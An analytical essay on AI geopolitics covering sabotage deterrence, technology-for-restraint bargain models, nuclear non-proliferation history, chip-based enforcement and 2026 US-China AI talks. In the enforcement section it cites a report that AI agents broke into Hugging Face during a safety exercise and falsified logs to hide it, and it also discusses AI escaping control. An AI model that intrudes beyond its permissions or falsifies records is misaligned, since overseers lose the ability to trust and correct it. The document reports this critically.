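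MAIM and the RAND strategy disagree about whether data centres should be vulnerable to attack. Under MAIM they should be, because a project is less frightening to other states if they can stop it. RAND's researchers want data centres to be able to survive an attack, so that launching one isn't worthwhile. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another critique of MAIM, also favours resilience, combined with mutual restraint and assurances. Mueller doubts that the United States could keep its AI industry vulnerable even if it wanted to, since the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies. These companies already build data centres in many places to find enough electricity, so sabotage will probably become less effective even without a government decision.

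### Threatening a nuclear power

Fearon, whose 1995 article underlies much of the case for expecting preventive war, doubts that AGI would justify one. In his chapter of the Kreps collection, he argues that a state with nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike does not need to match its rival's economy or army. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. If China's missiles still worked after the United States developed AGI, China could fall far behind and remain safe from conquest. In the worked example, *p* would then matter much less, because neither side could fight a decisive war without suffering unacceptable damage.

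AGI would change this only if it allowed its owner to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons in a single strike, or to stop nearly all of them in flight. Fearon considers both very unlikely. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores and destroy them at the same time, with thousands of components working correctly in an operation nobody could rehearse. A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a desperate state could smuggle a bomb into the country. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, take more seriously the possibility that AGI could upset deterrence. Mueller adds that governments act on what they believe, so even a false belief that a rival could soon disarm them might lead them to attack.

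The leader's nuclear weapons also make an attack on it dangerous. Suppose the two states in the example would split the savings from peace equally. The rival would then receive 50 at today's odds and 10 after the shift, so an attack certain to stop the project would be worth 40 to it. If it would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, it should not accept more than a 4% chance of starting one. Secretly spoiling a training run might carry only a 0.5% risk of nuclear war, an expected loss of 5, so it would be worth trying if the chance of success were better than one in eight.

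These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why covert sabotage is a more believable threat than an air raid. Mueller similarly argues that attacks that require few resources may tempt a government even when they will probably fail, and he notes that the victim may not know whom to punish.

Secrecy is much less useful for extracting a concession. A state that demands a model in return for leaving a data centre alone has to identify itself, and it may have to prove that it can do the damage. If it demonstrates its access to the developer's network, the developer can fix the vulnerability. Threatening missile strikes avoids this problem, but such strikes are the attacks most likely to start a nuclear war, and the leading state has good reason to doubt that its rival would launch them to obtain a model.

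The rival may still be the more determined side. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the outcome depends partly on who cares more. A government that feared for its survival might accept more risk than one that only wanted to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman similarly suggest that a rival might risk a limited attack, expecting the leader not to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But a rival that desperate would want the dangerous project stopped, and it might not trust any offer to share the results.

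### Halt or share?

Israel's campaign against Iraq's nuclear programme followed several of the steps in MAIM. In the late 1970s France was building Iraq a research reactor, known as Osirak, near Baghdad. Israel feared that it would produce plutonium for a bomb and tried to persuade France to abandon the sale. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up parts of the reactor in a French warehouse, and in June 1980 somebody in Paris killed an Egyptian scientist who worked for the Iraqi programme. Many historians attribute both attacks to Israeli intelligence. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin then declared that Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction.

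Israel never asked Iraq to share its technology. It wanted the reactor gone, and it could achieve that without Iraqi help. In this respect, force suits a demand to halt much better than a demand to share. An air force can destroy a data centre, but bombing can't make a developer explain its training methods, and a government under threat can hand over a faulty model or leave out an important step.

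Israel gained less than it hoped from bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argues that Iraq had no committed weapons programme before the raid and began a secret one because of it. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. It never built one, largely because of the Gulf War and the inspections that followed. An attack on a commercial AI project could similarly lead the victim's government to take over the project and hide it, which would make the rival's next decision harder.

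Osirak is a limited guide to AI because Israel, which almost certainly had nuclear weapons already, had nothing to learn from Iraq. Attackers of nuclear programmes have generally been more advanced than their targets. A state that trails in AI would want the technology for itself, so unlike Israel, it would have a reason to demand a share. It would also be threatening a stronger, nuclear-armed country. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked, even though it was far stronger than China.

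The Soviet Union was the trailing state from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. It relied on spies and its own scientists rather than threatening war to make the Americans hand over the design. China has similar means of obtaining American AI today.

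## When would a leading state trade technology for a rival's restraint?

A trailing state can worry the leader just by continuing its own research, even if it never threatens war. If the leader fears losing the race or accidents in its rival's laboratories, it may offer technology in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines when such a bargain would hold. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. The only public version appears to be a July 2022 draft marked as preliminary, so its results are less secure than those of a published paper.

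### A race in which the leader can share

The model has two states, each with a stock of AI knowledge counted in discoveries, and the leader starts with more. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its own payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν. It also causes a failure with probability φ, such as an accident or a tool that criminals misuse, and every failure lowers both states' payoffs by λ, whoever caused it. The state with more knowledge then decides how much of its surplus to give to the other. Transferred knowledge carries no risk of failure because the leader has already tried it out.

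Each discovery is worth α per period, which a state keeps in full if only it has the discovery and splits equally with its rival if both have it. A leader that shares a discovery therefore gives up half of that value.

Both states are also trying to reach what Stafford and Trager call transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither knows how many discoveries it will take. Each new discovery at the frontier has probability θ of being that breakthrough. When one state reaches it, the race ends. The winner gains τ in every later period, and the other state loses κ.

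If neither state responds to what the other has done, they race until one reaches the milestone or the follower falls so far behind that it gives up. But they can also sustain a bargain in which the follower does no research and the leader shares one of its older discoveries whenever it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. Under the bargain, the leader is certain to reach the milestone first, the follower keeps gaining knowledge without having to do the research, and both suffer fewer failures because only the leader is experimenting.

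### Neither too close nor too far behind

A large lead can prevent a race because the follower sees no point in running it, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. They find that this happens only when discoveries bring fairly small immediate benefits compared with the harm from failures. When the benefits are larger, even a follower with almost no chance of winning keeps doing research to get them. The leader, safely ahead, then sees little reason to share its technology.

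In that case a deal may require the follower to be close enough to frighten the leader but far enough behind to settle for second place, which they call the Goldilocks effect. In one calculated case, a deal was possible only when the follower was exactly two discoveries behind. When the gap was one discovery, the follower preferred to race, and when it was three or more, the leader preferred not to share.

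A simpler example, the author's own rather than Stafford and Trager's, shows why. Two states are racing, each new discovery is equally likely to come from either, and each discovery at the frontier has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the milestone. A follower that is *g* discoveries behind wins with probability ½ × (1 ÷ (1 + √0.1))^*g*, or about ½ × 0.76^*g*. Each further discovery it falls behind cuts its chance of winning by about a quarter.

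Suppose that winning instead of losing is worth 100 to each state. Apart from the milestone, the deal is worth 30 to the follower in free knowledge and savings on research. The leader loses 25 by sharing, after allowing for avoided accidents. The follower accepts if its chance of winning is worth less than 30, and the leader makes the offer if removing that chance is worth more than 25.

| Discoveries behind | Follower's chance of winning | Value of that chance | Follower accepts? | Leader offers? |
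|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 29% | 29 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 22% | 22 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 13% | 13 | Yes | No |

If winning is worth only 50, the follower accepts at every gap in the table, but the leader never offers, because even a close follower's chance is worth 19. If winning is worth 200, a deal becomes possible at a gap of five. Stafford and Trager found the same surprising pattern when they cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1. No gap then allowed a deal, because the leader no longer had enough to fear.

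High stakes can therefore make a bargain possible, but they also make its failure worse. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a separate model and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory.

The gap between the United States and China may be too small for a deal to work. Chinese developers trail by months, so Beijing may think it can win. Each improvement in AI also brings in money at once, and Stafford and Trager find that if these immediate benefits are high enough, no gap, however large, prevents a race. The gap is also hard to measure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI restraint, distinguishes the calendar lag (the time since the leader was where the follower is now) from the catch-up time (how long the leader could pause and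 still be ahead). The two may differ if the follower learns from the leader's discoveries, and negotiators would need to know the catch-up time.

### Why knowledge can work where money fails

The leader could instead pay the follower not to do research. This keeps the leader's knowledge secret, but the gap widens with every discovery the leader makes. In the example, a follower that starts two discoveries behind has a chance of winning worth 29. After the leader makes two more discoveries, that chance is worth only 17, so the leader will pay less to remove it. Eventually the follower may be so far behind that it would not race even without payment, and the leader can stop paying.

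A follower that expects this will resume the race before reaching that point. The leader knows this and stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal may never begin. A single large payment at the start is no better, because the follower can take the money and continue its research. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems by keeping the follower a constant distance behind, so it can always threaten to resume the race.

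Stafford and Trager found that in some cases only payments work, and in others both payments and knowledge transfers do. Transferring knowledge works better than paying when discoveries come quickly but the milestone is probably far away. Rapid discoveries soon bring a paid follower to the point where payments stop, while a follower that receives knowledge can expect to benefit for a long time.

Keeping the gap constant may also make the follower more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Being ahead or behind affected players' choices, and the best predictor of unsafe play was the opponent's previous move. These findings came from exploratory analysis after the experiment's two planned hypotheses had failed, so they need to be replicated.

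Cheating weakens a bargain but does not always destroy it. Stafford and Trager first modeled a follower that could do research in secret, at the risk that an accident would expose it. In some cases the follower gained from secret research, so the leader would not share. In others, such as when the milestone was distant or failures were very harmful, the follower did better by keeping the agreement. They then modeled a leader whose discoveries the follower could not see. The leader had to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals, and the deal could collapse through bad luck. If the leader found nothing new for a while, it would run out of discoveries to share, and the follower could not tell whether the leader was cheating.

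*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two developers that both agree to slow down, and its results are less encouraging. Racing remains a stable outcome whenever detecting cheating takes any time. If the danger is too small compared with the gain from going faster, no agreement to slow down holds, however quickly cheating is detected. Publishing models' capabilities before their release helps because it shortens the delay in detecting cheating.

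Stafford and Trager's bargain is also hard for the follower to accept. The leader does not share the final discovery, and it owes the follower nothing once it has won. A government that expects the winner to dominate it will value even a small chance of victory very highly. It may also prefer sabotage, which Stafford and Trager leave out of their model and suggest for later work. Their bargain can therefore keep the two states from racing only until one gains a decisive advantage, and it does not solve the commitment problem that arises then.

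### Reactors in return for no bombs

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the closest real example. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The nuclear-armed members also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

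By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it, but their original plan did not offer those states civilian technology in return. Other governments objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within a decade. Washington and Moscow revised the draft from mid-1967 and added guarantees on civilian technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because these states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were not so close that they would refuse the deal.

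Dane Swango, a scholar of the treaty's origins, disputes that the treaty was a trade of this kind. He points out that the United States was not committed in 1968 to helping states that gave up the bomb, and that it shared nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning over the other governments, whatever the United States intended. They also cite Rebecca Gibbons, who found that some states joined later to get civilian technology. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most large suppliers began to require such commitments from their customers.

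About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits the non-proliferation regime with containing the spread. But American protection also gave West Germany and Japan a reason to forgo the bomb, even without help with reactors, so the low total does not show how much the offer of technology contributed. Scholars still disagree about whether civilian nuclear help spread the ability to make weapons, and *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a "robust debate" over whether the regime has done more harm than good.

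The states that stayed out of the treaty fit the model fairly well, because a government that has the weapon, or expects to have it soon, gains little from a promise of reactors. France and China already had the bomb when the treaty opened for signature, and they joined only in 1992, as recognised nuclear powers. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. India later got civilian technology anyway, after the main supplier countries exempted it in 2008 from their rule against nuclear trade with states that did not accept full inspections. The exemption weakened the link between restraint and reward.

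North Korea's case shows how such a bargain can fail on both sides. It joined the NPT in 1985 but continued to produce plutonium. In 1994 it agreed to freeze that work, and the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and a supply of fuel oil. The reactors were supposed to be ready by about 2003, but builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. That autumn the United States accused North Korea, apparently correctly, of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

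The NPT's bargain was also easier to police than one over AI would be. Power reactors normally run on uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb, and inspectors can measure enrichment. A general-purpose AI model has no such dividing line between its civilian and military uses. In 1968, both superpowers were pressing weaker states to sign, whereas the follower that matters most in AI is itself a superpower.

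### The offer that Moscow refused

The United States had tried a bolder bargain in June 1946, when it alone had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would spread the peaceful benefits. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

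Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that all states would ban and destroy nuclear weapons before discussing controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December the United Nations' atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

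In *International control of powerful technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years 1944 to 1951 and concluded that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology seems dangerous enough. The support in 1946 did not include the Soviet Union.

Stafford and Trager's model suggests two reasons for the refusal. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb and a programme of its own, so it may have been too close to building a bomb to accept a deal. The American promise was also hard to trust, because Moscow would have had to open its mines and laboratories before the United States gave up its bombs, and by then it might have lost the ability to threaten a race. The plan shared this problem with payments that the leader could stop.

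Other explanations are at least as plausible. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, and he expected the United Nations to side with the Americans. Historians disagree about whether any terms acceptable to Congress would have satisfied him. The episode therefore fits the model but is only weak evidence for it.

### Benefits, power and safety

The best-known AI proposal modelled on the nuclear bargain is Chips for Peace, by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy. Its name echoes Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. As Justen summarises it in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a group of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI safety at home and prevent the spread of the most dangerous AI capabilities. They would share benefits with members to compensate them for the burden of regulation.

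Such a trade might attract states that have no prospect of building frontier models. They would give up little, like the many countries that joined the NPT but had never planned to build a bomb. Persuading China to stop frontier development would take far more. Justen therefore distinguishes benefit sharing, which largely preserves the balance of power between giver and recipient, from power sharing, which shifts it towards the recipient. Money and monitored access to a model normally count as benefits, while model weights, offensive military technology or a veto over how a state uses its best systems count as power. The boundary is blurred because a large enough payment that the giver cannot take back also makes the recipient more powerful.

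A state that stops its own frontier programme loses power, and benefits that its rival can withdraw may not make up for this. Justen suggests that China could halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the deal. This would preserve the threat that Stafford and Trager's bargain depends on. But he concedes that such tools may fail once a leader becomes strong enough to break any promise without serious consequences. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly predicts only soft commitments to share benefits, because binding ones are probably not technically feasible.

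Rewards for restraint can also encourage racing. In the worked example, a follower three discoveries behind gets no offer, but it would get one if it caught up by a single discovery. Justen warns that states might speed up their AI programmes to have more to bargain away.

Another form of power sharing would give several states control of the same system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests designing AI to take account of the beliefs and values of more than one user. A state that expects a say in how the first powerful system behaves has less reason to race to build its own. Rival governments would still have to agree on which instructions the system should follow when theirs conflict.

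Safety research is easier to share, because the leader may benefit even if it gets nothing in return. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that these early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

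AI safety work is often hard to separate from the technology it is meant to make safer. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as a safety method, but it also made models far more useful. Joint safety work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, expose secrets, or let a participant plant a hidden flaw in shared tools. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that common safety protocols and methods of verifying agreements may be particularly suitable for cooperation. Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons are riskier to share, since they draw on secret knowledge about those weapons.

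*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that sharing safety techniques would signal a wish to avoid a race, and that if one state found and shared a method of controlling advanced AI, other states would probably adopt it. They would have a strong reason to do so, provided the method did not slow them down much. Such sharing is closer to a gift than a trade, because the recipient does not have to promise restraint.

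### Chips that enforce a promise

A bargain would be easier to trust if neither side could break it quickly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that would see and encrypt everything going in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The second processor could prove certain facts about the chip's work, such as that a training run stayed below a given amount of compute, without revealing anything else. It could also block work that broke an agreed rule.

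Such chips could give a rival lasting use of a model without giving it a copy. The developer would encrypt the weights so that only particular chips in the rival's own data centre could decrypt them. The rival would send its questions to those chips and get answers that nobody else could read. It could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. But the developer could not withdraw the model, as it could with ordinary network access.

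Privacy would prevent the leader from watching for misuse, so the leader would have to rely on safeguards built into the model. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip cannot determine whether someone is looking for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them.

The model would also become outdated. In Stafford and Trager's terms, private access is closer to a payment than to shared knowledge, because the recipient doesn't learn how to build a successor and may fall further behind. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a rule under which chips would not run a new model until its developer had shared it. They think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model. They also consider giving states a veto. In the simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI compute.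 A version that required several states to approve each large training run would be more targeted but harder to build. Followers could use either veto to demand a slower pace or a share of the technology.

Only some of this existed when Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025.

| Component | Purpose | State in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Keeps a model and its data encrypted and lets a chip prove how it is set up | On sale, but not yet for work spread over several AI chips |
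| Seals, sensors and cameras | Show that somebody has tampered with a machine | Available, but not built to stop a determined state |
| Sealed enclosure secure against foreign governments | Protects keys and model weights | Not developed for AI chips |
| Proof of how much compute trained a model | Verifies a limit | Under research |
| Joint approval of training runs | Gives each state a veto | Proposal only |

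Rival governments would also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest having each bloc make its own security processor, putting both in every device and locking the device if their outputs differ. They also propose taking apart a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would need many such chips, so sampling might deter it. But stealing a model might take only one, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking it.

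Even if the devices in these chips worked perfectly, a country that can make its own AI chips could eventually leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones, though others would have time to notice and respond. The millions of chips already in use also lack the devices.

Petrie and colleagues estimate that an agreement would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, governments saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and they valued victory at not much more than 1.5 times a continued balance. If a continued balance is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, cheating has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so these figures are roughly the break-even point. A government that valued victory at twice a continued balance would cheat unless it saw a much greater risk of catastrophe.

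### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to much less than any of these proposals. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which make the same commitments, although the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also promised faster work on military crisis communications, but describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

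The statements do not define an incident or say what each side must disclose. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites in the other country without authorisation.

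Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went slightly further in a November speech. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would transfer a little know-how, and it is close to the common protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent mentioned no means of checking compliance,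 and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a person had approved a drone's target.

Neither side is known to have offered frontier models, weights or training methods in return for restraint. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share the American lead with China, and that experts expect incident reports instead of technological cooperation. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American developers needed to stay ahead. He added that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that limits on remote access would remain. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the meeting left unresolved.

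The size of the gap may be part of the reason. Chris McGuire, the former American official who criticised the chip licences, told a panel the September results might be close to the limit of what current relations allow. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Stafford and Trager's model, a follower that believes this would refuse to stop even if the leader offered to share.

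### Could AI systems enforce the bargain?

Some writers expect advanced AI to make much larger bargains possible. Citizens can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them, but no institution has had enough power over rival states, and enough of their trust, to enforce agreements between them. An AI system might do so if it reliably followed fixed rules. Rival governments could jointly train such a system, inspect it and give it control of some weapons, with instructions to use them only against a state that broke the agreement. It could also examine each side's secrets and report only whether that side had complied.

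If AI systems could negotiate a deal and hold the stronger side to its promises, states would have little reason to fight over a coming shift in power. Governments would have to trust those systems, but they would not have to understand every detail of the deal.

That trust is the main weakness of the argument. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and reliably predict how it will behave, and one side might secretly corrupt a jointly trained system. A secure chip could prove which model was running but not what the model would do in a crisis. In July 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. A government would need very strong evidence before it gave such a system control of weapons.

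A binding settlement could also be a bad one. It would reflect the distribution of power when the parties signed it, and it might bind their successors permanently. If the negotiating systems served the leaders of a few powerful states, those leaders could divide the gains among themselves and leave their own citizens and weaker states unable to change the terms.

Timing may be the hardest problem. The faster AI improves, the more quickly power shifts and the less time governments have to build and test a system that both sides trust. Before the system is ready, one state may gain a decisive advantage and no longer need a bargain, or its rival may attack because it expects this to happen.

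## Is a balance between AI powers safer than a single leader?

No institution or machine can yet enforce a bargain between the United States and China, so peace between them depends partly on the distribution of power. A leading state that considers sharing AI with its main rival has to judge whether a smaller gap in power would make war more or less likely. Political scientists have disagreed about the effects of such gaps since long before AI mattered.

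### Parity and preponderance

The balance-of-power school holds that rough equality keeps the peace because neither side can expect an easy victory. The preponderance school holds that a clear leader keeps the peace because weaker states dare not attack it and it can usually get its way without fighting.

A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory, the best-known form of the preponderance view, in *World Politics* (1958). He thought war was most likely when a rising state that disliked the international order was catching up with the state that led it. Robert Gilpin described how this happens in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A dominant state sets rules that suit it, power later spreads to other states, and the rules stop reflecting who would win a war. Germany's challenge to Britain before 1914 is the usual example.

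The United States also overtook Britain, but without a war, so the theory includes a further condition for war, that the rising state is dissatisfied. Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, treat equal power as the opportunity for war and dissatisfaction as the willingness to fight. They find the theory's logic compelling and its evidence impressive, but criticise how scholars had measured dissatisfaction. Without a good measure, anyone can explain a peaceful transition afterwards by calling the challenger satisfied.

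Statistical tests have not settled the matter. Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) notes that Siverson and Tennefoss found equality more stable, while Kim and Moul found preponderance more stable. In Powell's own model, war is least likely when the existing division of benefits matches the division the two states would expect from fighting, so neither equality nor preponderance is safer in itself.

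For example, suppose two states divide a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The follower holds 30 and has a 30% chance of winning it all in a war, so it expects 20 from war and prefers peace. If the leader shares AI and raises that chance to 50%, the follower expects 40 from war, and the leader must give up another 10 to keep the peace. But if the follower held 50 when its chance fell to 30%, the leader would expect 60 from war, more than the 50 it holds, and be tempted to attack. Sharing AI would then remove the temptation by raising the follower's chance to 50%.

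| Theory | If the leader shares AI with its main rival | If the leader moves further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | War becomes less likely | The leader may attack or make harsh demands |
| Power transition | War becomes more likely if the rival is dissatisfied | The rival has less chance of winning and less reason to fight |
| Powell's model | War becomes less likely only if power moves closer to the existing division of benefits | The same condition applies |

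China claims Taiwan and objects to American alliances in Asia, so it fits power transition theory's description of a dissatisfied challenger. The theory therefore counts strongly against sharing AI with China, unless the United States also settles some of those disputes.

### The years with one superpower

The best recent evidence about a single leader comes from the period after the Cold War. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American predominance was durable and peaceful. He reasoned that no other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, which also had the means and the motive to calm disputes among other states.

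Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), replied that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59%. He counted years for each great power separately and found that great powers had spent only 16% of their years at war during the Cold War, and 18% between 1816 and 1945. The comparison exaggerates the change because the Cold War figure includes the Soviet Union, which rarely fought other states directly. Korea and Vietnam account for nearly all of the great-power war years in that period, so the United States alone was at war about 30% of the time, and that share roughly doubled after 1989.

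Monteiro attributes these wars to the lack of a second great power. A small state that quarrels with the only great power has nobody to protect it, so it may try to arm itself, and the great power may attack to stop it. He agrees that great powers do not fight each other in such a system, though this is true by definition when there is only one.

In his reply, Wohlforth (2012) conceded that his original argument was incomplete, because peace among the major powers also depended on the United States choosing to stay involved in their regions. But he called the statistics a "very convoluted way" of describing Iraq and Afghanistan. By other measures, such as the number of people killed or the chance that a given state is at war, he considered the period the most peaceful since the modern state system began in the seventeenth century.

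For relations among major powers, the record favours Wohlforth, but it covers only two decades. It also offers little evidence about how a state could safely become the only great power. The United States reached that position because the Soviet Union collapsed. An American government that reached it through AI would first have to surpass a nuclear-armed rival that could see what was happening.

### The case for an American lead

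Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for such a lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to take over AI research, which might take systems from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. Developers might then need to pause for six months, or move much of their compute to safety research. A country with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would probably keep racing for fear of losing.

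A longer lead could make deployment much safer. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of escaping control if its developer deploys it at once, and every three months of safety work halves that chance. Using all of a two-month lead for safety work would reduce the risk to about 13%, while using all of a six-month lead would reduce it to 5%. But the rival may still deploy an unsafe system later, so the leader also needs some way to influence what others build.

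Aschenbrenner proposes a non-proliferation regime led by the United States. An alliance of democracies would enforce safety rules and offer other countries peaceful uses of AI in return for compliance. He does not expect a treaty between equals to hold, because each side would be tempted to break it and reach superintelligence first.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made similar arguments. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain military superiority through AI and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the West's position after the Soviet collapse. In January 2025 he wrote that denying China millions of chips might make the world unipolar for a time, and that AI able to improve AI might make the advantage last.

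The American government wants to lead in AI but shows less interest in using its lead for safety. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a White House framework from March 2026 that refers to a national strategy of "global AI dominance". In May, Trump postponed an order that would have created a voluntary government review of new models. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before release. A lead gives a government more time for safety only if it is willing to use that time, and Trump treated the lead as a reason to avoid even a short delay.

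The current lead is also only a few months, so a six-month pause could use up all of it. A non-proliferation regime would be even harder to impose. The United States was near the peak of its dominance in 1998, yet it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. Enforcing rules on China would mean threatening a much stronger country than either, and one that already has nuclear weapons.

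### The case for balance

Advocates of balance worry about what a state might do once nobody could resist it. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone with superintelligence would struggle not to use it to crush opposition. He trusts American institutions to limit this danger more than he trusts the Chinese Communist Party. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) disputes that those institutions would survive. A system more powerful than the armies of the great powers would also be more powerful than Congress, the courts and the police, so the few people who controlled it could ignore all three.

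A balance of power between states would be only a partial remedy. The United States and China could each limit what the other did abroad, but neither could protect the other's citizens from their own government, so two equally powerful states could each have a ruler whom nobody at home could remove.

A large lead may also push the weaker side into taking risks. AI Frontiers uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to illustrate the danger of arms races, and cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war was between one in three and even. At the time, the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to narrow the gap. Defenders of an American lead can reply that he then removed them. Historians disagree about whether American superiority made him do so, and Kennedy also secretly promised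 to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

Equality can make agreements easier to reach. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up and neither side had to accept permanent inferiority. Ferguson draws on the Cold War to argue for a similar détente based on AI arms control. He sees two barely controlled races today, one among companies and one between the superpowers, and expects that slowing the race between the superpowers would ease the one among companies.

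Near-equality in AI could be less stable than near-equality in missiles. By 1972 neither superpower could gain much from having a few more missiles, because each could already destroy the other. If AI can speed up its own improvement, a lead of a few weeks might grow quickly, and two evenly matched states would both have reason to skip safety tests. The danger is greatest if winning the race would give one of them complete dominance.

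### Can a lead become decisive?

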